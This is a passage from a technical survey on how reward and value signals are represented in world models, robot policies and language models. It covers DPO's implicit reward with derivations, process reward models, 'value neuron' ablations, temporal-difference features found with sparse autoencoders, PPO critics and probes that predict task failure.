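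*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) studies the wrong scenes that world models generate. Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter model, closely based on Dreamer 4, on video from 200 simulated tasks. It often produced smooth, plausible futures that differed from what would really happen, and they found three kinds of failure. The encoder sometimes replaced an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one, for example by redrawing a new maze with the walls of an old one. The model sometimes ignored the actions it was given. Long rollouts could include impossible events, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

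Errors in the encoder or the model could make predicted reward misleading. An encoder that reconstructs mazes with the wrong layout might also put a moved coin back in its usual place, and the predicted reward would then be reasonable, but for the wrong scene. If the model's predictions don't depend on actions, the predicted reward will be much the same for every candidate future, which could make the agent look indifferent between them.

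The failures were concentrated where training data was sparse. Hansen and Wang developed three checks for them that need no extra training. The first decodes a predicted state into an image, encodes it again and measures the change. The second measures how unstable the prediction is while the model computes it, and the third repeats the prediction with different random noise and measures the disagreement. All three tracked the real error on 9,000 held-out sequences. But they detect errors in the scene, so a reward predictor could still be wrong about a scene that passes all three.

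### Robot value heads that can't rank actions

Some recent robot policies, called world action models, output a short sequence of movements, a prediction of what the scene will look like afterwards, and a value estimate. The robot could in principle predict the results of several candidate movements and carry out the one with the highest estimated value.

Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, tested whether this works. They fine-tuned the value head of one such model, Cosmos Policy, on 1,200 of the policy's own attempts at simulated kitchen tasks. After fine-tuning, the value head rated a situation that led to success above one that led to failure 87 to 90% of the time, up from 53%.

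Gao and colleagues also tested how well each method ranked candidate movements at a single decision. They saved the simulator's state, tried each candidate from there, and let the policy finish the task several times, because one success might be due to luck later in the attempt. Candidates sampled from the policy were nearly identical, so they also made some by shifting the planned movement by about 2, 5 or 10 centimetres. They calculated the rank correlation between each method's scores and the candidates' success rates, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. Averaged over eleven sets of kitchen tests, the value head's correlation was 0.01. A linear probe trained on the model's imagined futures reached 0.19, about the same as a probe on the real futures (0.15).

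The value head had learned mainly to tell situations apart. For example, the chance of success might be 80% from an easy starting position and 30% from a hard one. A value head that outputs those two numbers predicts success well, even if it can't distinguish a movement with a 30% chance from one with a 35% chance. Some of the missing information was present just before the output. A probe on the activations that feed the value estimate had a correlation of 0.11, but the final step reduced this to almost nothing.

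Gao and colleagues used these findings to build a selector with two separately trained parts. The first predicts whether the policy's planned movement will fail, and the second ranks the shifted alternatives only when the first predicts failure. The selector raised success from 76.9% to 81.6% on a set of tasks with altered layouts and starting positions, and from 62.6% to 69.8% on tasks it hadn't trained on. Choosing by the value head instead lowered success by 8 to 10 percentage points compared with the policy's own movement, about as much as choosing at random. On the training tasks, a ranker given only the current scene and the direction of the shift did nearly as well without the imagined futures.

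## The implicit reward inside models trained with direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training language models on human preferences, doesn't add a value head or reward predictor to the model. It trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, labeled to show which one people preferred, and never gives a response a numerical reward. Researchers can still calculate an implicit reward from the model's probabilities. A value head or reward predictor is a separate output, so it can conflict with what the agent does, but the implicit reward is always consistent with the policy because it is another way of writing the policy's own probabilities.

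### Deriving the reward

DPO grew out of a method with two stages. Developers first train an explicit reward model, a separate network that scores responses, on the human comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores while keeping it close to a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

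The KL divergence is the average of $\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ over the responses that $\pi$ produces. It is zero when the two models are identical, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Without this penalty, the language model could drift towards responses that the reward model scores very inaccurately.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the reward model. For any reward $r$, define the policy

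$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the KL term depends on the policy, and it is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of that policy:

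$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy gives them 0.73 and 0.27. The log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, and adding $\beta \log Z = 0.62$ to each recovers the rewards of 1 and 0.

For a real language model, nobody can calculate $Z(x)$, because it sums over every possible response. Comparisons don't need it. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

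$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the term cancels in their difference. This leaves the implicit reward, $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. DPO adjusts the language model so that the implicit rewards predict the human labels.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training moves the log-probability of A from −50 to −40 and that of B from −40 to −45. A's implicit reward is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 and B's is 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is $\sigma(1.5) = 0.82$. The size of the next update on this pair is proportional to the probability assigned to the wrong preference, which is 0.18 if people preferred A and 0.82 if they preferred B.

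The implicit reward measures how much training has changed a response's probability, not how probable the response is now. If A's log-probability had gone from −60 to −50 instead, its reward would still be 1.0, but the trained model would be about 150 times more likely to produce B than A.

### What the missing term leaves open

If every response to a prompt earned 100 more points, $\beta \log Z(x)$ would rise by 100, but the log-ratios, the human preferences and the best policy would stay the same. The overall level of reward for a prompt therefore can't be inferred from the preferences or the policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the log-ratio form can still represent any set of preferences that fits the Bradley–Terry model. It fixes the level separately for each prompt, so that $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ averages 1 over the reference model's responses.

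The implicit reward compares responses to one prompt, but it can't show whether one prompt is a better situation than another, which is what a critic estimates. The responses to a prompt with only terrible answers can have the same implicit rewards as the responses to a prompt with only excellent ones. The implicit reward is therefore more like an advantage than a value estimate.

Calculating the size of the differences also requires knowing $\beta$, which maps log-ratios to units of reward, according to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). Assuming a $\beta$ of 0.5 in the example would give a difference of 7.5 and a predicted preference of 99.9%. The same paper notes that ordinary DPO learns from the direction of each preference and ignores its strength. A large difference in implicit reward therefore doesn't show that people felt strongly.

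An implicit reward of zero is not a neutral score either. The average implicit reward over the reference model's own responses is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which is negative whenever the trained model differs from the reference. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses this to explain why the responses that people preferred often become less likely during DPO. Developers commonly fine-tune a model on the preferred responses first and use the result as the reference, so the preferred responses are typical of the reference model and their average implicit reward has to fall.

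For example, the log-probability of a preferred response might fall from −40 to −42 during training, and that of a rejected one from −45 to −60. With β = 0.1, their implicit rewards are −0.2 and −1.5, and the model gives the correct preference a probability of 0.79. But both responses have become less likely, and the lost probability has moved to responses outside the pair, which the preference label gives no direct information about.

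### Reading the reward token by token

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. *From r to Q* treats each token as an action and the text so far as the situation. If the model maximises reward with the same penalty for leaving the reference model, the best policy chooses token $a$ after text $s$ with probability

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}$$

Here the action value $Q^*$ and the value $V^*$ include both the reward and the penalty. A language model turns its raw output scores, called logits, into probabilities with the same kind of formula, so the logits multiplied by $\beta$ can serve as action values.

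With $\beta = 0.1$, logits of 3 and 1 correspond to action values of 0.3 and 0.1. Adding 50 to both logits would raise the action values to 5.3 and 5.1 without changing the probabilities. A researcher can therefore read the differences between tokens' action values but not their absolute level, so the logits don't reveal the model's estimate of how well the whole response will turn out. The arbitrary shift plays the same role as the bonuses in reward shaping.

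The implicit reward of a single token is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

where $s'$ is the text with the new token added. This has the same form as a temporal-difference error without discounting. A token can score highly because it earns reward itself or because it improves the prospects for the rest of the response. When someone adds up the scores for a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt.

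The derivation assumes that the chosen token determines the next state. This holds while a model writes an answer, but fails if a user replies or a web page loads halfway through. The two responses in each comparison must also start from the same prompt and end at a point after which no more reward follows. The policy must also be optimal for the reward in question. A model trained on limited data is optimal for its own implicit reward, which may differ from the reward behind people's choices.

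To see whether the token scores make sense, Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. The writer of one post had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and was offered 38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed a correct summary to say the offer was 250,000 for a management position. Both errors showed up in the token scores, which hardly changed elsewhere, even though training had only compared whole summaries. This is encouraging, but it comes from a few examples that the researchers judged by eye.

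They also tested beam search, which keeps several partial responses at each step and continues the most probable ones. According to their derivation, this amounts to searching for high reward. Keeping five candidates raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own by 10 to 15%. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. Searching harder for the highest score can therefore select responses that the learned reward scores too highly, much as it selects actions that a critic overestimates.

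### How well the implicit reward judges new responses

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models trained on the same preference data and from the same starting models, which had 2 or 7 billion parameters. These explicit models replace the language model's usual output layer with a linear layer that gives one number. The researchers trained each model on one of three datasets, then measured how often its reward ranked the preferred response higher.

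The explicit model was more accurate in only 52% of the experiments on new examples from the training dataset, but in more than 90% of those on five other datasets. Across five kinds of shift, the implicit reward's accuracy fell by 3% on average and 7% at most. It also did worse when Lin and colleagues changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the responses, by generating new ones with Llama 3 8B.

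These losses are modest, but they affected further training. In one experiment, a DPO model generated new responses, either an explicit reward model or the implicit reward was used to select the better ones, and the model was trained on the results. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 on an instruction-following test had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

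Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap between implicit and explicit reward models to surface wording. In their simplest experiment, each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit rewards were almost always higher for the response that disagreed.

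The reversal happens because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so raising one lowers others. If training makes "Yes" more likely at the start of an answer, "Sure", which means the same, may become less likely. Likewise, making one expression of disagreement less likely can make another more likely. An explicit reward model instead computes its score from hidden activations, which tend to be similar for sentences with similar meanings.

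The effect was smaller but still clear on ordinary datasets. The table gives the average accuracy over six language models.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New examples | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
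| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explanation accounts well for the implicit reward's collapse on maths from another dataset. It does not explain the implicit reward's lead on maths and code after training on chat, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open. Lin and colleagues found that the two kinds of reward are about equal on familiar data, but in these results the implicit rewards trained on chat were 10 points behind even on familiar data.

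Other researchers had suggested that an implicit reward is less accurate because the language model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle where writing an answer is much harder than checking one. The solver must find a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. The language model failed to produce a single correct route, but its implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones on new networks with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit reward model's 98.0%.

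A model can score correct answers above incorrect ones and still almost never write them. To score them 1 point higher with $\beta = 0.1$, it needs to make them at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more likely. If a correct answer started with a probability of one in a trillion trillion, it would still be extremely unlikely. Razin and colleagues also trained implicit rewards without a reference model, and explicit ones that used the activations at every token, but neither change accounted for the gap.

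A more recent test, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), found a similar result. Each prompt called for a particular style, such as a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers, so that only one of four responses was suitable. An explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly. A DPO model from the same family, also with 8 billion parameters, ranked 55.4% correctly, which is not far above chance.

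### Scoring the steps of a solution

Some developers use implicit rewards to judge the individual steps of a mathematical solution. Models that do this, called process reward models, usually need a label for every step. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, trained theirs only on whether the final answer was correct, then calculated the log-ratio for the solution up to step $t$, written $y_{\le t}$. This partial score is a kind of average of the implicit rewards that the finished solution might get:

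$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big|\, y_{\le t} \big]$$

The partial score averages over all the ways the reference model might continue, giving extra weight to those with the highest implicit reward. If half the continuations have an implicit reward of 1 and half have 0, the partial score is 0.62 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.93 with $\beta = 0.1$. It approaches the ordinary average of 0.5 as $\beta$ grows and the maximum of 1 as $\beta$ shrinks. The partial score is therefore an optimistic action value. The score for a single step is the change in the partial score from that step.

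Yuan and colleagues tested the step scores by having three language models write 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem and using the scores to pick one. Average accuracy was 50.4% with the DPO version, compared with about 39% for a single solution. It was 47.8% with their version of Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling many continuations from it, and 48.4% with another implicit version, which learned from single solutions instead of pairs. Collecting data and training took about 39 times as much computation for Math-Shepherd as for this other implicit version. The DPO version took the least computation of the three.

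The equation above holds for any two language models, trained or not, because probabilities add up to 1. It guarantees that a partial score is consistent with the implicit rewards of all possible endings, but those rewards may be wrong. Training checks them only on the complete solutions in the data. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves the scores of individual steps poorly determined. If a two-step solution should score 1.0 in total, the model can give the steps 0.5 each, or 1.5 and −0.5, and fit the label equally well.

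They instead trained the log-ratio of every partial solution, divided by its length, to predict whether that attempt ended correctly. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained this way had an average F1 score of 39.1 on a test of locating errors in solutions, compared with 27.8 for DPO and 25.4 for the method of Yuan and colleagues. The gap was much smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model (45.6, against 42.4 and 42.2). At that size, all three methods were almost equally good at choosing among complete solutions, so success at choosing a good answer is weak evidence that the step scores are right.

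Misplaced credit can make the scores useless for training. Gao and colleagues trained the smaller model with GRPO, and with only the final marks as reward, it averaged 14.5% on five sets of maths problems. Adding step scores from DPO lowered the average to 14.0%, while adding scores from the new method raised it to 16.3%.

### What the implicit reward says about goals

A DPO model is guaranteed to act optimally for its implicit reward, so observing that it does doesn't show that this reward is the model's goal. *From r to Q* shows that any language model's probabilities are optimal for some reward over tokens, even if the model has only learned to predict text or has random weights.

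In the corridor example, suppose the starting model walks left or right with equal probability and the trained model walks right 99% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward is 0.07 for walking right and −0.39 for walking left. These values stay the same if someone moves the coin to the left and the model still walks right 99% of the time. In CoinRun, the critic responded to the wall while the policy ran through it, and researchers learned something from that mismatch. The implicit reward is computed from the action probabilities, so it can't provide such independent evidence. To find out whether the model pursues the coin, a researcher still has to move the coin and see whether the probabilities change.

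The implicit reward also leaves out anything that the reference model already did. If the reference model went for the coin 99% of the time and training didn't change that, the implicit reward for going for the coin would be zero, even though the trained model would still almost always do it. The trained policy is optimal for the combination of implicit reward and closeness to the reference model, so a researcher who wants to know its goals has to examine the reference model too.

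A model can have a sensible implicit reward and still behave badly. Yuan and colleagues gave their reward models maths problems to solve directly. The DPO version, which was the best at choosing among other models' solutions, solved 25.8% of the problems, down from 45.2% before training. The version that was worst at choosing was the only one to improve, to 46.6%. The DPO version probably got worse because training widened the gap between correct and incorrect solutions in the data while moving probability to other, worse responses. Its rankings alone might wrongly suggest that it had become more likely to answer correctly.

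The implicit reward is more useful for finding out what the model learned from the preference data. A researcher could write pairs of responses that differ in one respect, such as length or flattery, and compare their implicit rewards over many prompts. If the flattering version usually scores higher, training has favoured flattery relative to the reference model, whether or not the people who collected the data intended it. Sampling responses might reveal the same thing, but a researcher can also calculate the implicit reward for responses the model almost never writes. Given the results on paraphrases, each pair would need several wordings, or the test might only detect a preference for particular words.

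Comparing the models on single words requires another precaution. If a token's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its log-ratio is 6.9, while a rise from 10% to 50% gives only 1.6. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, therefore multiply the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

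$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The rare token's score is then almost zero, and the common token's is 0.48. To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned a Gemma model to favour ten words related to authority, so they could check the score against words they knew the training had favoured. The score recovered these words better than the alternatives they tried.

They then used it to compare two models from different companies, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. The prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. The implicit reward for turning Gemma into Llama was highest for "Freedom" and, apart from a formatting symbol, lowest for "Love". "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of models from the two families. This is a consistent difference in how the models answer, but neither model was trained from the other, so this implicit reward was not used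 to train either of them.

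## Signals of expected success in policies without a value head

A DPO model's implicit reward is another way of writing its probabilities, so it can't show whether the model also represents how well it is doing. That information might be in the model's hidden activations, even if training didn't require a value estimate. If so, a researcher could read it with a probe while a language model works on a maths problem or a robot reaches for a pot.

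### Why a policy might encode its chance of success

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, by Guowei Xu and colleagues, starts from the same kind of ideal policy as DPO theory, where the log-probability of an action depends on its action value minus the value of the situation. Such a policy might therefore represent both values, but it could also rank actions without computing the value of the situation, which is the same for every action. Xu and colleagues offer the argument only as motivation.

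One reason to expect a policy without a value head to estimate its chance of success is that the estimate would be useful. Partway through a solution, a model has to continue, check a step or start again, and the best choice depends on how likely the current approach is to work. Even a model that only predicts text could use an estimate of success, because a solution that has gone wrong usually continues differently from one that is going well.

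To test for the estimate, researchers need the true chance of success at each point. Language models make this fairly easy, because anyone can feed a partial answer back in and let the model finish it again. If $K$ completions earn marks $R^{(1)}, \dots, R^{(K)}$ of 0 or 1, the estimate is

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R^{(k)}$$

When the true chance of success is 50%, the typical error is 18 percentage points with 8 completions and 3 points with 256. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) points out that the result depends on the model that wrote the completions. A stronger model might reach the correct answer from the same partial answer more often. Marking the completions also requires the correct answer, so the test can be used to train or check a probe but can't replace one when nobody knows the answer.

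Many studies use a target that is easier to obtain, the score from a single attempt. This score can mislead because an attempt with a 60% chance of success still fails 40% of the time.

### Value neurons

Xu and colleagues trained a small non-linear probe with temporal-difference errors, then read its prediction at the end of the question, before the model had started its answer. They scored the probe by AUC, the probability that it gives a higher prediction for a question the model goes on to answer correctly than for one the model answers incorrectly. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

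They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those that had the smallest weights. The AUC hardly fell even when fewer than 1% of the inputs remained. Each input is one coordinate of the hidden state. The paper calls these coordinates neurons, and the ones that remained "value neurons". Results were similar for several model families and for coding and instruction-following tasks.

The predictions were modestly accurate. Across four models and two sets of questions, the value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe on the whole hidden state and 0.52 for asking the model how confident it was. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it predicted success better than the value neurons did on both sets. Some of what the probe detects before the answer begins may therefore be simple cues to difficulty. At the end of the answer, the AUC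 was mostly above 0.8.

Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have created these neurons. Xu and colleagues selected the top 1% of neurons in a base model and in two models trained from it by reinforcement learning. Each trained model shared about 45% of its value neurons with the base model, compared with about 1% expected from random selection.

### What happens when researchers switch them off

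In an ablation experiment, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero and tested the model on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. For comparison, they also removed random neurons, neurons important to a probe that predicts the next token, and neurons ranked highest by Wanda, an existing measure of importance. The unaltered model solved 75.2% of the problems.

| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Next-token neurons removed | Wanda's top neurons removed |
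|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The model clearly needs something in these neurons to solve problems, but that may not be an estimate of success. A model that had lost only that estimate should still solve many easy problems, where it rarely needs to check its work or change course, so the fall to 1.2% suggests much broader damage.

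Xu and colleagues tried to rule this out with questions that test factual recall. Removing the value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 82.2% to 66.2% on the science questions in ARC. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one factual-recall test and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. The removal therefore hurt reasoning more than recall, but reasoning also takes many more tokens than recalling a name. If removing the neurons gave every token a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, a 10-token answer would be unaffected about 99% of the time and a 700-token solution about 50% of the time, even if the damage had nothing to do with reward.

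Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary and name two possible confounds. A probe trained on different attempts might select different neurons, and the selected neurons may overlap with coordinates whose activations are unusually large. Zeroing a coordinate that normally stays between 49 and 51 is a huge change, even if all the information is in the small variation around 50. They tested four known methods of locating unusually large or influential parts of a network, and removing those parts left accuracy on MATH500 between 65.8% and 76.0%. However, they ran these tests only in layer 2, where zeroing the value neurons did the least harm. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication that improved their understanding of these results.

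Zeroing a neuron can push activations outside their normal range, so *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) instead replaces the neuron's activation with the one it has on a different input. The paper's conclusions held with either method, so zeroing isn't always misleading. For value neurons, a researcher could copy in activations from a problem that the model usually fails. If the neurons carry expected success, the model should behave as if it were doing badly, for example by checking its work more, without losing the ability to do arithmetic.

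### Dopamine neurons

Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to predict changes in expected success. They split each solution into paragraphs and estimated the chance of success at every boundary from repeated completions. The change across a paragraph is a temporal-difference error, and they kept only paragraphs where it was larger than 0.3. They named the probe's most important inputs "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that signal errors in predicted reward.

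In selected examples, one neuron in layer 5 peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. The overall relationship is much weaker, with a rank correlation between predicted and measured changes of 0.28 averaged over all layers, or 0.15 when smaller changes are included. Removing the top 20% of value neurons from earlier layers shifted the layer 5 neuron's peaks and dips, while removing random neurons had little effect. This suggests that value neurons are connected to the group this neuron belongs to, but the paper illustrates the connection with only one neuron.

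A harder test uses the probe to choose between continuations of the same solution. The model wrote four candidates at each paragraph boundary, and the probe picked one. Accuracy on MATH500, averaged over three models, was 72.3%, against 66.1% for picking at random and 67.3% for asking the model how likely each candidate was to be correct. Choosing by the difference in log-probability between the trained and base models, which is the implicit reward from DPO theory, reached only 63.5%. Since the candidates shared a question, the probe must have detected more than the question's difficulty. Xu and colleagues used the best layer for each model, which may make the probe's advantage look somewhat larger than it is.

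### Temporal-difference signals for rewards in the prompt

A language model can also track rewards that appear only in its prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a simple game. In each round, the model went left or right to reach one of two situations, then chose left or right again for a reward. The prompt recorded the earlier rounds, and the model's weights never changed.

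The model often learned the best choices within 30 rounds. A Q-learning program predicted its choices better than a similar program that used only immediate reward, which suggests that the model took later rewards into account. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of all 80 layers and compared the features with the Q-learning program's temporal-difference errors. The best-matching feature, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with these errors. The feature's activation jumped when the researchers unexpectedly changed the rewards or where a choice led.

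Switching off that feature made the model play worse and less like the Q-learning program. Switching off the feature least related to temporal-difference errors did not make the model's choices less like the program's. Forcing the main feature to a strongly negative value made later features match action values and temporal-difference errors less closely.

In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of a separate Q-learning agent that was learning to cross a grid. Llama's features correlated with that agent's action values, and four of them had correlations of at least 0.75 with the agent's temporal-difference errors. Switching off those four made Llama's predictions much worse, while switching off control features had little effect. Because Llama was predicting another agent's moves and received no reward for reaching the goal, a value feature in a language model may represent another agent's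 expected reward rather than the model's own.

The third task had no reward. Llama read a random walk through a network of named points and predicted the next point. One feature still had a correlation of 0.60 with the temporal-difference error of a program learning which points tend to follow which. Switching that feature off lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Temporal-difference signals can thus help predict sequences that involve no reward. Demircan and colleagues note that they trained new autoencoders for each task, so nobody knows whether features found in one task work in others. They also chose the best match from a very large number of features.

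### Critics in language-model training

Developers who train language models with PPO add a critic, usually a copy of the language model that outputs a single number. Comparing the critic's estimates with the average reward from repeated completions of the same text is a useful test for probes too. If a large network trained only to make these estimates does poorly, a small probe on the policy's activations needs the same test.

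In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) compared the critic's estimates with the success rate of 256 completions sampled from each step of a maths solution. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of the measured rate. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the critic's accuracy started low and rose to about 65%. For most of training, the critic was close to chance at picking the best of five possible next steps sampled from the same point. Its errors also grew over the course of a solution.

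A critic can explain most of the variation in returns, the usual measure of its quality, without distinguishing good steps from bad ones. These critics explained 70 to 90%. Suppose the model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. A critic that outputs 0.9 throughout every attempt at the first and 0.1 throughout every attempt at the second explains 64% of the variation in returns, but its output doesn't show which steps helped. The robot value head that couldn't rank movements had much the same weakness. Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic's estimates with estimates from nine completions per step, and training reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 to 3 times faster.

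Newer work explains part of the problem. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that critics still distinguish good responses from bad ones but stay nearly flat within a response, even where repeated completions show a sudden jump in the chance of success. In the standard setup, every position in a response has the same target, the final mark $R$. For estimates $v_1, \dots, v_T$ with average $\bar v$, the training loss splits into two parts:

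$$\text{average of } (R - v_t)^2 \;=\; (R - \bar v)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(v)$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(v)$ is the variance of the estimates within the response, so the second part penalises any variation. For a response that earns a mark of 1 after a breakthrough halfway, estimates of 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 have a loss of 0.2025 + 0.1225 = 0.325, while a flat 0.55 has a loss of 0.2025. With unlimited data the true values would still have the lowest average loss, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues add that neighbouring positions share nearly all their text, so their training updates push the critic in almost the same direction and make its estimates more alike.

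Their remedy applies the loss at only three well-separated positions in each response. This reduced the critic's error by 36% at 30% of the way through the response, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%, and the policy also improved. *TPPO* (2026) trains a critic to model how value changes along the response. On problems from AIME, a maths competition, its estimates were closer to the results of repeated completions than those of an ordinary PPO critic at every position tested, though its error still grew towards the end. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that, as models grow, generative critics fit a fixed set of values better than critics that output one number.

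Some language-model training still uses critics, though they don't always help enough to justify training them. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared PPO, which trains a critic, with GRPO, which doesn't, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better with small batches, while GRPO matched or overtook it with larger ones. The batch size GRPO needed to catch up was larger for longer and more complex tasks. Developers of long-running agents may therefore have more reason to train a critic, which would give researchers an explicit value estimate to compare with probe results.

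### Probes for answer correctness

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested whether a probe that predicts correct answers also tracks the chance of success. They used versions of the language model Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They sorted wrong solutions by how often the model succeeded when it repeatedly completed them from the points tested. Some problems were beyond the model from the start. Some attempts were near misses, which the model could still have completed correctly from any point tested. Others contained a fatal step partway through, and completions after that step succeeded at most 10% of the time.

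The probe was trained on final marks and had an AUC of 0.81 for both models. But a classifier given only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77. Much of what the probe found was therefore available from the text alone. The probe may also have used position as a shortcut, since *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that linear probes can recover how far a model is through its reasoning.

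At the end of the larger model's wrong solutions, the probe still estimated at least a 50% chance of a correct answer in 47% of near misses and 81% of attempts with a fatal step. An estimate of success should be lower for attempts with a fatal step, because they were much less likely to recover. A model can proceed smoothly from an early mistake to a wrong answer, and the probe may be responding to that smoothness. A second probe, trained partly on repeated completions, reversed the order using the same activations. The activations evidently contain enough information for either result, so the result depends on how the researcher trains the probe.

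No single probe located the fatal step better than a rule that used only the solution's length. The task is difficult partly because a step counts as fatal only if the chance of success stays low at every later point in that attempt, and a probe applied to the solution so far has no access to those points.

### Robot policies that encode coming failure

A similar test is possible with robots, because a simulator can return to a saved moment and run the policy again from there. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, studied OpenVLA, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. OpenVLA learned by imitating demonstrations, without any reward. They recorded 500 attempts, about half of them successful, at ten household tasks, and trained simple classifiers to predict the outcome from the policy's activations or from sparse autoencoder features.

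They also estimated a point of no return for each failure, after which restarted attempts succeeded at most 10% of the time. Before that point, the classifier using sparse features separated failures from successes with an AUC of 0.71. An alarm set to go off at a predicted failure probability of 0.5 caught 88% of failures in time, but it also went off in 64% of successful attempts. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduced false alarms to 14%, but the alarm then caught only 33% of failures in time.

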